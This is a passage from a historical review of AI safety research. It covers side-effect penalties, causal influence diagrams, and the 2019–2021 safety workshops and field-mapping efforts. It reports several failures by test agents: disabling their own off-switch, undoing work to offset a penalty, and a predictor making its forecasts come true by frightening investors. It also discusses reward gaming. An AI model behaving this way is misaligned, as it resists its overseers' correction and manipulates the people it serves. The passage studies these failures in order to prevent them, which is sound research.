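The weight of the penalty matters because some tasks require irreversible changes. A robot crossing a room should walk round a vase, since the detour takes only a few seconds, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a penalty large enough to outweigh the time saved by walking into the vase, but not the reward for making the omelette. A strict ban on irreversible actions would forbid breaking the eggs as well as the vase.

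They measured deviation by what the agent could still bring about. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ],

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. It is 1 if the agent is already at y, and with γᵣ below 1 it shrinks as y gets further away. If γᵣ is exactly 1, reachability is the best chance of ever getting to y. The simplest penalty is then 1 − R(s; s′), which grows as it becomes harder to return to the baseline. But this penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next ninety-nine.

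Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state in the set of possible states, S:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

For each state s, the formula takes the reachability of s from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the agent's current state. It ignores gains and averages the losses.

An invented room with four states shows how this works. The robot is either by the wall or at the door, and the vase is either intact or broken. Let γᵣ be 1, and let the baseline be a robot that stays by the wall with the vase intact. From there all four states are reachable, because the robot can still break the vase later. If it walks straight to the door and breaks the vase, it can never again reach the two states with an intact vase, so

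d = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

If the robot goes round the vase, it loses nothing and d is 0. Suppose reaching the door scores 1 and the detour subtracts 0.1. The direct route then scores 1 − 0.5β and the detour scores 0.9, so the robot takes the detour if β is above 0.2.

With a second vase the room has eight states. Breaking one vase makes four of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both makes six unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75, so the second vase adds half as much as the first. In a room with many vases, breaking k of them gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so breaking more after the tenth adds almost nothing to the penalty. The formula also gives a vase the same weight as anything else that can be whole or damaged, including a person. Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting the states by how much people value them, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

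### Penalties that create their own problems

A poor choice of baseline can be as harmful as a poor choice of measure. In one small test world, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, in which nobody has eaten the sushi, an agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

The inaction baseline, a comparison with a passive agent like the one Amodei and colleagues had suggested, removes this incentive because the customer eats the sushi in that case too. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase that will break when it reaches the end of a belt. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so after the agent collects its reward for the rescue, it is penalized at every step for the intact vase. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

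They therefore preferred a baseline from the other side-effects paper at the workshop, *Conservative Agency* by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019). The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, so the rescue incurs a penalty only once, when the agent earns the reward. This comparison can miss delayed effects, because a vase that the agent puts on a belt is still intact one step later. The remedy is to compare two simulated futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start.

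Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure in gridworlds, tiny environments made of squares, and averaged 20 runs of each. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour, and a score of 0 means the undesired behaviour. The table shows relative reachability with a discount factor of 0.99.

| World | Undesired behaviour | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
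|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the customer's dish off the belt | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | Rescues the vase, then puts it back | 0.98 | Good | 0 | Good |
| Box | Pushes a box into a corner, where it is stuck | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

The agent did well without any penalty in the sushi and vase worlds, so these mainly test whether a penalty makes a harmless agent worse. Only the box world tests whether a penalty improves a careless agent. The results from the three worlds are good evidence against the two simpler baselines, but weaker evidence that the stepwise baseline prevents side effects in general.

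The way they chose β is a larger obstacle to practical use. For each penalty and world, they tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden performance function of the kind Leike and colleagues had introduced. Someone deploying a robot in a new building has no such function to tune against, and would have little need for a penalty if they had one.

Krakovna and colleagues did not claim a complete solution. They computed reachability between all pairs of states, which is impossible in larger worlds. Twenty objects that can each be whole or broken have about a million arrangements, and so about a trillion pairs. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing causes a crash, so an agent compared with that baseline gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

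### Conservative agency

Alexander Turner was a graduate student at Oregon State University, advised by Prasad Tadepalli, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell was at Berkeley. They began from the fact that designers rarely get a reward function right the first time. Designers write one, watch what the agent does, and correct it. They can tolerate a factory robot going to the wrong place, but if it breaks expensive equipment, correcting the reward function won't undo the damage. Turner and colleagues wanted the agent to preserve its ability to pursue the correct objective, even though nobody yet knows what that is.

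They thought this was possible because one accident usually affects many objectives at once. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor. An agent that stays able to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the correct one. They called the method attainable utility preservation (AUP). Its penalty uses Qᵢ(s, a), the total discounted reward that an agent could collect if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued auxiliary goal i as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the definitions are

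PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s).

Dividing by SCALE stops the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. λ plays the part of β.

The room with one vase also illustrates this penalty. The table gives invented Q-values for three auxiliary goals. For simplicity, each route to the door counts as one action.

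| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Straight through the vase | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total change | 0 | 11 | 2 |

SCALE is 10 + 6 + 4 = 20. With λ at 0.67, the value used in the experiments, the direct route scores 1 − 0.67 × 11/20 ≈ 0.63. The detour scores 0.9 − 0.67 × 2/20 ≈ 0.83, so the robot takes the detour.

Both routes make the second goal easier, and the robot is penalised for that as well. Turner and colleagues included gains in the penalty because an agent about to be switched off could hide or disable the switch, which would greatly increase what it could achieve compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not cover this.

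Comparing single steps is still not enough. Suppose the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch and its one auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 per step. With their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty is 1 instead of 250. For the full version of AUP, they therefore simulated both choices several steps ahead, as in the conveyor-belt case.

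They tested the method in five gridworlds:

- Options: the agent can push a crate into a corner, where it is stuck.
- Damage: it can bump into a person who is pacing up and down.
- Correction: it can disable its off-switch.
- Offset: it can rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt.
- Interference: it can stop a pallet on its way to a person.

The agents had no information about these side effects. Most of them used 30 randomly chosen auxiliary goals, though five were enough in the crate world. In the table, "Pass" means the best available outcome. Each of the last three rows changes one design choice. Two change the comparison state, and the other changes the rule that gains count as well as losses.

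| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without look-ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
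| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The comparison with relative reachability is less decisive than it looks, because Turner and colleagues tested a version that used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with their own design choices. Krakovna and colleagues agreed that counting only losses can lead an agent to disable its off-switch, but warned that penalising gains may also hinder changes people want.

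Full AUP succeeded with a perfect model of its world, which it used to look nine steps ahead. The version that learned without a model failed Correction, the test most relevant to whether people can stop a system. Too much caution also made the agent useless. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so its reward for success was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, that reward was negative and the agent never finished its task.

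In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner extended the gridworld results, reporting that AUP also produced conservative behaviour in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life. He had discussed conservative agency and a second, more general paper, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", on the podcast AXRP in 2021. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the weight λ while the system runs, instead of fixing it in advance, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

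### Diagrams of what an agent has reason to do

A third paper from the session, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), compared whole plans for building safe AGI by drawing each one as a graph. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it tries to maximise, and the remaining nodes are facts about the world. Solid arrows show what causes what, and dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it decides. One example is a system rewarded for predicting share prices accurately. If traders read its answers, an arrow runs from the answer to the state of the market, and another from there to the reward. The system could therefore predict that a company will be worthless in a week, frighten investors into making this true, and collect full reward. In an alternative design, the reward depends on a hypothetical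 world in which nobody reads the answer, which removes the path from the answer to the reward through the actual market. The paper includes similar diagrams for systems that learn what people want from feedback, for two systems that debate in front of a human judge, and for collections of specialised AI services.

Safety engineers also draw causal diagrams, but usually to trace how a faulty component leads to a hazard. The system in the share-price diagram has no fault. It works as designed, and the danger comes from what the reward encourages. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that, for the same reason, the diagrams are poor at showing problems such as hostile inputs to an imperfect system.

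Later attempts to use the method met other limits. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) contains a diagram of an agent with an added safety layer, but the diagram also fits the agent without the layer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) continues the programme and reports that one family of safety methods was much harder to draw than expected. It solves this by using two diagrams for some agents.

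### The vase as a hazard

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry linen down a corridor with a vase in it. A safety engineer would first ask whether a broken vase counts as a harm. By Varshney's definition, a cheap vase might fall below the threshold, but glass on a floor where patients walk barefoot would not. The hazard, in Leveson's sense, is the state in which the robot moves so close to the vase that a small steering error would knock it over. The engineer could have somebody move the vase. Alternatively, the engineer could require the robot to stay half a metre away from fragile objects or slow down near them, and would then ask for tests that show it does.

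A requirement like this sets a limit, whereas Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues penalize side effects. In the room with one vase, a β of 0.1 makes the direct route worth 0.95 and the detour 0.9, so the robot breaks the vase. The penalty has to be finite for the robot to do tasks that require breaking something, such as the eggs for an omelette. Unlike a requirement, it also applies to objects nobody thought to list. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that constraints work well when designers know exactly what an agent must avoid. A hospital could therefore use requirements for the hazards its engineers have found and a penalty for those they missed.

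The safety case would need to cover the penalty separately. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) lists possible sources of evidence: the design, the development process, prior experience, testing and formal analysis. The penalty is part of the design. It gives the engineer a reason to expect fewer broken objects, but no estimate of how many fewer. Turner and colleagues also provide some formal analysis, a proof that the values the agent learns converge in the long run. Convergence helps make the agent's behaviour predictable, but the agent could still settle on a policy that breaks the vase. Their tests covered five gridworlds, and nobody had yet operated a real robot with such a penalty for long enough to provide prior experience.

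If the hospital used the penalty as a safeguard, the engineers would still have to demonstrate its effect in corridors like the ones where the robot will work. The 2026 method for calibrating λ comes closer to what they need, because it bounds how often something goes wrong, and a safety case can use such a bound. Somebody must still decide which outcomes count as undesirable and how bad each one is, since a single rate that mixes broken vases with injured patients would not be enough.

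The failed agents may be more immediately useful to engineers than the successful one, because they show that a penalty for side effects can lead a robot to undo its own work, interfere with what other people are doing, or resist being switched off. An engineer could list all three as hazards for any robot with such a penalty, and test for them.

The York framework and conservative agency are also both ways to prepare for correction after deployment. McDermid, Jia and Habli expected a system's behaviour to diverge from what its engineers had analysed, and Turner and colleagues expected the first reward function to be wrong. The hospital could learn from operating data that its robot needs a correction, and a conservative robot would be more likely to accept one and less likely to have caused irreversible damage by then.

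All three alignment papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the two on side effects cite each other, but none cites a safety standard or a work on hazard analysis or safety cases. The closest works they cite are in control theory. Krakovna and colleagues cite research that uses reachability to keep a flying robot within safe limits while it learns. Turner and colleagues cite a method based on Lyapunov functions, the tool that Ladkin had wanted for neural networks in flight control. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) cites work from both traditions, including York's guidance on autonomous systems and a paper on safety cases for advanced AI.

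## Two attempts to classify the field, 2019–2021

By 2019, researchers were using the term "AI safety" for work on poisoned training data, population ethics, broken vases and a drone's landing sensors. Two groups of workshop organisers each tried to put this work under one set of headings. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and her co-organisers took three headings from a DeepMind blog post and planned a workshop around them in May 2019. The organisers of SafeAI and AISafety wanted a map of the whole field that safety engineers, AI researchers and regulators could use, and were still recruiting people for it in 2021.

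### Specification, robustness and assurance

The DeepMind post, by Ortega, Maini and colleagues, was the one Rob Alexander had linked for the System Safety list in November 2018. Krakovna's workshop, Safe ML, met at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. The organisers' *Safe Machine Learning* describes specification as defining the system's purpose, robustness as designing the system to withstand perturbations, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling its activity before and during operation. Engineers, by contrast, use "assurance" to mean justified confidence in a system.

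*ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) lists four topics under each of the three headings and counts the accepted papers by subject. The table sorts those papers under the same headings. The five long-term papers are sorted by the problem each addresses.

| Heading | Topics | Near-term papers | Long-term papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Reward hacking; side effects; preference learning; fairness | 2 on fairness | 2 |
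| Robustness | Adaptation; verification; worst-case robustness; safe exploration | 14 on adversarial examples, 3 on safe reinforcement learning, 2 on verification, 3 on other robustness | 2 |
| Assurance | Interpretability; monitoring; privacy; interruptibility | 5 on interpretability, 1 on privacy | 0 |
| None of the three | | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an automatic emergency brake fails to stop for a wheelchair user in heavy snow. The failure could involve all three headings. The developers may have scored the detector on average accuracy, which can be high even if it misses most wheelchair users. This is a problem of specification. The snow may have looked unlike anything in the training images, which is a problem of robustness. The detector may also have missed wheelchair users for weeks without anyone noticing, which is a problem of assurance.

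One crash can therefore have causes under all three headings. This works for a researcher looking for other papers on the same difficulty, but it helps a safety engineer less, because the engineer starts from the crash and needs to find all its causes. The twelve topics also leave out hazard analysis, operator training and safety standards. Scalable oversight, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, has no topic of its own either, though preference learning and monitoring come close.

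The scheme does have an advantage over the list that Peter Ladkin had criticised in November, which sorted problems by how soon they would arise and so spread bias, side effects and human values over three periods. Krakovna and her co-organisers grouped fairness, side effects and learning human preferences under specification, because in each case a system may pursue an objective that differs from what people want. They hoped to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety, and a list sorted by time would have separated them.

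CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later published a series of briefs called "Key Concepts in AI Safety" with similar headings: robustness, specification, interpretability and the measurement of uncertainty.

### Who came to Safe ML

About 100 people attended. Of the 35 accepted papers, five were about long-term safety or value alignment and 14 were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give the wrong answer. Krakovna explains that there were so many because half of the near-term submissions were on this subject. The organisers had advertised a broad field, but authors submitted what they were already working on, as they had done for WAISE the year before.

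An invited and a contributed speaker covered each heading:

- On specification, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who also co-wrote *Conservative Agency*, spoke about stating the alignment problem in terms of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a goal from someone's behaviour. David Krueger presented a paper on hidden incentives.
- On robustness, Ian Goodfellow argued for defences that change over time. Avraham Ruderman showed how a search for the worst case can uncover surprising behaviour, such as an agent that fails to find the goal in a simple maze.
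- On assurance, Cynthia Rudin argued that people can have models they understand without giving up accuracy. Beomsu Kim explained why training on adversarial examples makes part of a network's workings easier to interpret.

All six talks were about machine learning, and none of the speakers appears to have come from safety engineering. Krakovna does not name the panellists, so a safety engineer could have sat on a panel. But the organisers wanted to bring together the fields of reinforcement learning, formal verification, value alignment, fairness and security, and did not mention safety engineering.

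They were nevertheless asking some of the engineers' questions. They asked how to show that a system works as intended without a formal specification of what it should do, the difficulty Salay and colleagues had raised about recognising pedestrians. They also asked whether developers could bound the probability of a catastrophic failure, as Ladkin had demanded they do for flight control. Ruderman's search for rare failures would have been familiar to anyone who injects faults into a system to see what breaks.

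### Why a solution may not transfer

The panels looked for overlaps between research areas. They concluded mainly that better interpretability would help with every safety problem. They also suggested that work on adversarial examples could help with value alignment, because an agent that games its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for its reward function.

In the usual study of image classifiers, an attacker starts with a picture x and looks for an altered picture x′ that the model gets wrong, subject to

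‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is small enough that a person would barely notice the change. An agent that games its reward carries out a similar search. It looks for the behaviour b with the highest reward R(b), and may find one for which R(b) is high but the real value to people, V(b), is low.

Someone on the panels warned, however, that although near-term and long-term problems are often similar, their solutions may not transfer. Some near-term solutions might not be general enough to help with value alignment. Comparing the two searches makes this plausible. A defender of an image classifier knows the right answer for x, so x′ should have the same one, and can train the model on many such pairs. The designer of a reward function usually has no such pair. In one case from Krakovna's database, an aircraft-landing algorithm produced forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero. This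 was so far from an ordinary landing that a defence that assumes a small ε would not have helped. Goodfellow made a related point about present-day attacks, urging researchers to look beyond small changes to the original data.

The five long-term papers also vary in how useful they could be to an engineer with a present-day system. Krueger and colleagues showed that an agent can have an incentive to change the tasks it faces. In their example, a household robot must predict whether its owner will want coffee, and it wakes the owner early because that makes the prediction easier. They demonstrated the behaviour in experiments and showed how to avoid it. Their paper is hard to classify. The robot's objective is at fault, which is a specification problem, but the title refers to distributional shift, which belongs under robustness.

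Ryan Carey tested quantilization, in which an agent chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the actions a person might take, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Such an agent takes any particular action at most 1/q times as often as the person would. If the person's expected harm is C, the agent's is therefore at most C/q, or ten times C when q is a tenth. Carey changed three standard test environments so that the reward the agent saw differed from the true one. In all three, the quantilizing agent avoided gaming the reward and earned more true reward than either an imitator or an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. An engineer could use a bound like C/q in a safety case if someone had measured C for the people the agent copies.

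Vanessa Kosoy worked on traps, states from which an agent can never make up what it has lost. Regret is the reward an agent misses compared with the best possible behaviour, and in a trap it grows in proportion to time. Kosoy's algorithm hands some actions to an outside adviser and keeps total regret growing more slowly than time, so that

Regret(T)/T → 0

as the number of steps T increases. Bragg and Habli had worried that a learning system might have to do something wrong to find out what is safe. An adviser removes some of that need, but the safety of the system then depends on the adviser's judgement.

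Kenton and colleagues tested agents in gridworlds that the agents had not seen in training. Combining several models and training a separate classifier to block dangerous actions each helped the agents avoid catastrophes. The two methods balanced safety and performance differently.

The fifth paper, by Clark and Hadfield, fits none of the three headings. It proposes that governments require AI developers to buy regulatory services from private firms, which the governments would supervise. The headings cover what designers do to a system, so they have no obvious place for the institutions around it. Dobbe criticized the research tradition that began with *Concrete Problems* for the same omission.

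### The maps that the Landscape organisers had to work with

The SafeAI and AISafety organisers began the AI Safety Landscape three months after Safe ML. They included John McDermid of the University of York, who joined after contributing the invited paper at Macao, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. Espinoza and colleagues described AI safety as a newly "legitimate domain" that stretched the limits of traditional safety engineering, thereby placing it within the engineers' discipline from the start. They wanted a generally acceptable outline of the subfields that people working on AI safety should know, including each one's needs, practices and gaps. The outline might later grow into a body of knowledge, the reference work that established engineering professions use to define what practitioners should know.

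They hoped to coordinate with the makers of three existing maps. One was DeepMind's three headings. Another was the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Research Landscape*, an interactive diagram of technical research on making AI robust and beneficial, which combines several research agendas with papers from AI and machine learning. A reader can point at a topic for a definition, click on it for a discussion, or point at the orange line between two topics to see how they are related. The same material is also available as a paper. Mallah was its lead author, according to Long Now Boston, which hosted him as a speaker. The map was online by early 2017, when Krakovna (2017) gave its address at the end of a set of slides, and its welcome page was still online in September 2026.

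The third map was the Body of Knowledge of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which McDermid directed. The programme helped engineers demonstrate that robots and other autonomous systems are safe. York's guidance on operating environments, for example, repeats Koopman and Fratrik's headings and lists what engineers have to define before they can argue that a vehicle is safe.

Merging the lists of topics would not have been enough to combine these maps, because each divides the subject differently. The Future of Life Institute's map is organized by line of research, DeepMind's by kind of problem, and York's guidance by the work an engineer has to do. For example, Krakovna and Turner had each proposed a penalty for side effects. On a map of research, this penalty is one topic, linked to others on learning human values. Under DeepMind's scheme, it comes under specification. An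 engineer following York's approach would treat it as one feature of a design and would still need evidence that it works in a particular hospital corridor.

### From Macao to New York

The initiative began on the second day of the AISafety workshop in Macao, in August 2019. According to the call preserved by EasyChair, the organisers planned invited pitches on each "dimension" of the landscape, followed by structured panel discussions, and asked for position papers of two to four pages. They wanted preliminary agreement on the scope of the field, a simple set of top-level categories and a plan for further work, and they acknowledged that one meeting would not settle the details.

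No written report of the Macao discussion appears to be public. The proceedings have no section for the Landscape, and CEUR-WS published them on 30 July, 12 days before the workshop began. EasyChair's *SafeAI 2020*, the call for the next workshop at AAAI, promised to continue the discussion and again invited position papers.

The second meeting took place in Bloomberg's offices in New York on 6 February 2020, the day before SafeAI. Espinoza and colleagues recorded it in slides, which are the fullest surviving account of the initiative. The participants tried to agree on what they were building and for whom. They identified four groups of users: researchers, engineers in industry, regulators and policy-makers, and others such as journalists and the general public. They still had to work out how the landscape would benefit each group.

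They imagined an online tool that would adapt its layout to the user's situation, with a different starting point for each group. They were not sure whether it should be a wiki, and suggested organising it around questions. They also thought it might lead to formal standards. It would need a working group, moderators and some incentive for people to contribute.

At the start of the initiative, the organisers had asked for "more consensus" on terminology. In New York, the participants wanted to focus on "ontology and terminology mappings". A mapping requires less agreement, because each side can keep its own words. For example, an entry could explain that what an AI researcher calls specification gaming is often what an engineer would call a system that meets an incorrect requirement. A mapping would have been enough to clear up part of the argument on the System Safety list. But a standard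 needs one definition of each term, so the participants would still have needed consensus if they wanted the tool to lead to standards.

### Objections to the draft categories

The participants also discussed the draft categories. They asked whether they could build on existing classifications or had to start again, and recorded seven comments:

- The top-level category should either cover every related property that makes a system trustworthy, or split into several. Ethics might become a category of its own.
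- Policy and governance were missing.
- Design and implementation might need a place.
- So might architecture, perhaps with run-time monitoring as a subgroup.
- Systems engineering practices might belong with the aspects of process.
- Interaction between machines might need a place.
- "Foundations" could be divided into theory on the one hand, and context and risk assessment on the other.

These comments imply that the draft had a category for foundations and covered run-time monitoring and process somewhere. Most of them concern engineering matters, namely architecture, implementation, process and risk assessment. None concerns reward hacking, side effects or human values, which might mean that everyone was content with where the draft placed these problems, or that few people in the room worked on them. The slides list three organisations as likely main contributors: York's programme, the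 Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, and DEEL, a French and Canadian project on dependable and explainable machine learning. None of these was mainly an alignment group, which suggests the second explanation.

Some participants doubted that the engineers' usual methods were enough. The slides include a call for ways to validate and approve systems with many "unknown unknowns", and the question of whether risk assessment needs a different approach, perhaps one based on the study of machine behaviour. In the debate with Ladkin, Olwen Morgan had also worried that engineers cannot assess failures they have never imagined. The participants also wanted an important role for the social sciences, including psychology and economics.

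### Should the map include AGI?

The New York participants disagreed about whether to include AGI. The slides give the arguments without naming the people who made them. The argument for including it was that a range of AGI safety problems, such as value alignment and explainability, have important counterparts in present-day systems. The argument against was that AGI is still hypothetical, and that some of its safety problems differ from those of existing systems and will not arise until developers build more powerful ones, so they may matter less to engineers and regulators in the near term.

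Both arguments can be right, because one is about "a range" of problems and the other about "some" of them. The problem of keeping a system's goals safe while it redesigns itself has a present-day counterpart in Bragg and Habli's safety argument. But in 2020, someone certifying a brake had little use for a plan to control a machine that is better than its operators at every intellectual task.

The Safe ML panels' warning weakens the argument for including AGI. If the problems are similar but the solutions do not transfer, an engineer who follows a link from explainability to AGI may learn why the subject matters but will find no method to use. The link is more useful to a researcher choosing what to study. The tool was supposed to show different material to different users, so the organisers could have shown the AGI material only to researchers.

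The organisers' own choices also made it harder to decide whether to include AGI. They wanted the landscape to contain "generally accepted knowledge" that applied to most AI safety problems, and little about AGI was generally accepted. But they had listed the safety of AGI systems as a topic for papers at both SafeAI and AISafety, so a landscape without it would have excluded work that they published.

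At least one organiser, Hernández-Orallo, seems to have preferred to include the long-term problems. In the summer of 2020 he published a two-page paper on the Landscape at a conference on dependable systems, with a subtitle that runs from "short-term specific system engineering" to "long-term artificial general intelligence". The conference was mainly for engineers, who, on the opposing view, had the least need to hear about the long-term problems.

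### What the organisers delivered

The morning after the New York meeting, the SafeAI organisers opened their workshop with a slide stating that the AI safety community must be "voraciously interdisciplinary if it is to be useful" (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020), in *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). They gave the Landscape ten minutes for an update and forty for a session of two papers. Behzadan and Baggili proposed a field of AI forensics, and Burden and Hernández-Orallo examined safety in terms of how general, capable and controllable a system is. The discussant was Alec Banks, the safety engineer who had proposed treating training data as requirements. Judging by their titles, neither paper proposed headings for the whole field.

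The New York participants had agreed on further steps. People from more than a dozen organisations had promised to contribute, and the organisers planned to release a specification document within "a couple of months". It would revise the categories, specify the form of the landscape, and explain how to govern and sustain it. No copy appears to be public. The organisers may have circulated a draft among the contributors, but later publications about the workshops do not mention one. *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program* (Bang, Barash and colleagues, 2020) describes the aim of the Landscape and reports no result.

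The pandemic is a likely cause of the delay. The organisers had planned to work mainly through open, face-to-face meetings at AISafety and SafeAI. The next was due in Japan in the summer of 2020, but the host conference moved to January 2021 and went online. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020* (Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues, 2020) had already come out in July, with a session called "AI Safety Landscape". People were still writing for the initiative, but its organisers had lost the face-to-face meetings where they planned to reach agreement.

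They then gave it a more formal structure, the Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS). On 8 February 2021, the closing slide of that year's SafeAI workshop invited participants to join the consortium (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2021), in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). Mallah was its executive director in 2021. According to the Future of Life Institute's short biography, *Richard Mallah*, the consortium recruited him because of his earlier work on mapping the field.

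On 1 October 2021, a directory of standards organisations and consortia added an entry for the Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS). The entry gives the consortium's purpose as developing an online, interactive knowledge base founded on consensus. For each area of AI safety, the knowledge base would cover terminology, technologies, research gaps, resources, the people and groups working in the area, and connections with other disciplines. This is close to what the participants had wanted in New York 20 months earlier, which suggests that the plan had survived, but there is little indication of how much of the knowledge base existed.

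The public record of the consortium ends with that entry. The directory still marks the consortium as active, but nobody has updated the entry since the day it appeared. It is unclear whether the consortium's website still exists or whether the knowledge base ever had any content. None of the organisers seems to have publicly explained why the work stopped, if it did. Mallah's biography puts his role as executive director in the past but describes him as a current co-chair of the two workshops.

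The Landscape was also a much harder project than DeepMind's scheme. A few researchers at one company could choose three headings without outside agreement, and Krakovna and her co-organisers could use them for a single event. The Landscape organisers needed agreement between professions, as well as moderators and a website maintained for years. In February 2020, individuals had offered to help, but the organisers had not yet written their proposal for sustaining the work.

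Other groups have since published maps of AI safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) builds on existing reports and research agendas and went through several rounds of comments and revisions. More than 100 participants from 11 countries, including Mallah, discussed a draft at a conference in April 2025. Because it is a document, it needs no moderators. *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (2025), from the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), is closer to what the New York participants had in mind, because it has an interactive online platform. GPAI had a team at the OECD to lead the platform's development, and designers and programmers to make it usable. A government school in Dubai has since taken over and expanded the project, which matches AI risks with methods for dealing with them, as *AI safety solutions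 mapping* describes.

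## The later workshops, 2019–2021, and who took part in more than one

The Landscape organisers never published a common set of headings, but all three workshop series continued. Between September 2019 and September 2021 they held seven more editions, with 115 papers and posters in total. From the founding workshops, one might guess that WAISE then narrowed to showing that learned components in vehicles and similar products are safe, and that alignment researchers took their papers to the AI conferences and then wrote fewer of them.

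### WAISE turns to safety arguments

WAISE (2019), the call for the second workshop, in Turku, kept side effects, reward hacking, distributional shift and simulation for safe exploration as topics, but dropped scalable oversight, values alignment, goals alignment and "loss of values". That left no topic about making a machine's values match people's. Stuart Russell stayed on the steering committee, but the other two AI safety researchers, Mark Nitzberg and Roman Yampolskiy, had left.

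SAFECOMP's *Conference Programme* (2019) lists ten talks and three posters for the day in Turku, none of them on alignment. Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki returned to their idea of partial specifications. Philip Koopman and three co-authors proposed a safety standard for fully autonomous vehicles. The organisers gave the last 50 minutes before the wrap-up to a session called "Towards a Body of Knowledge for Assured Robotics and Autonomous Systems", probably about the University of York's project of that name.

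SAFECOMP moved online in 2020, and the organisers of WAISE gave up the Lisbon hotel named in their call, WAISE (2020). According to SAFECOMP's *Program* (2020), the conference used Zoom for talks and a separate chat channel for discussing each paper. dblp's *39th SAFECOMP Workshops 2020* (2020) lists 11 papers for WAISE. Four refer to a safety case or safety argument in their titles, although the organisers of the first WAISE had not mentioned safety cases in their call.

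The 2021 edition covered a broader range of topics. One of the ten papers in dblp's *40th SAFECOMP Workshops 2021* (2021), by Mariya Tsvarkaleva and Louise Dennis, is about reward gaming in the AI Safety Gridworlds, DeepMind's small test environments. Reward hacking had been a topic in the calls for papers since 2018, but no earlier WAISE title had mentioned it. Other papers covered software that advises doctors and policy lessons from automated vehicles.

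WAISE narrowed until 2020 in the kind of work it covered, as engineers increasingly wrote about how to test a learned component, measure its uncertainty or argue that it is safe, whatever the product. It did not narrow to vehicles. Six of 17 titles referred to automated driving or vehicles in 2018, two of 13 in 2019, three of 11 in 2020 and three of ten in 2021, or four of ten if a paper on aerial navigation is included.

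The workshop also shrank every year, from 17 papers to 13, 11 and 10. The decline began before the pandemic. Growing interest in machine learning at SAFECOMP may have contributed, because engineers with finished results could now aim for the main conference. In 2020 the main conference had two sessions on "Assurance of Learning-enabled Systems". Their six papers included work by Ibrahim Habli, Rob Ashmore and Alec Banks, all of whom also wrote for the workshops.

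### SafeAI and AISafety under one team

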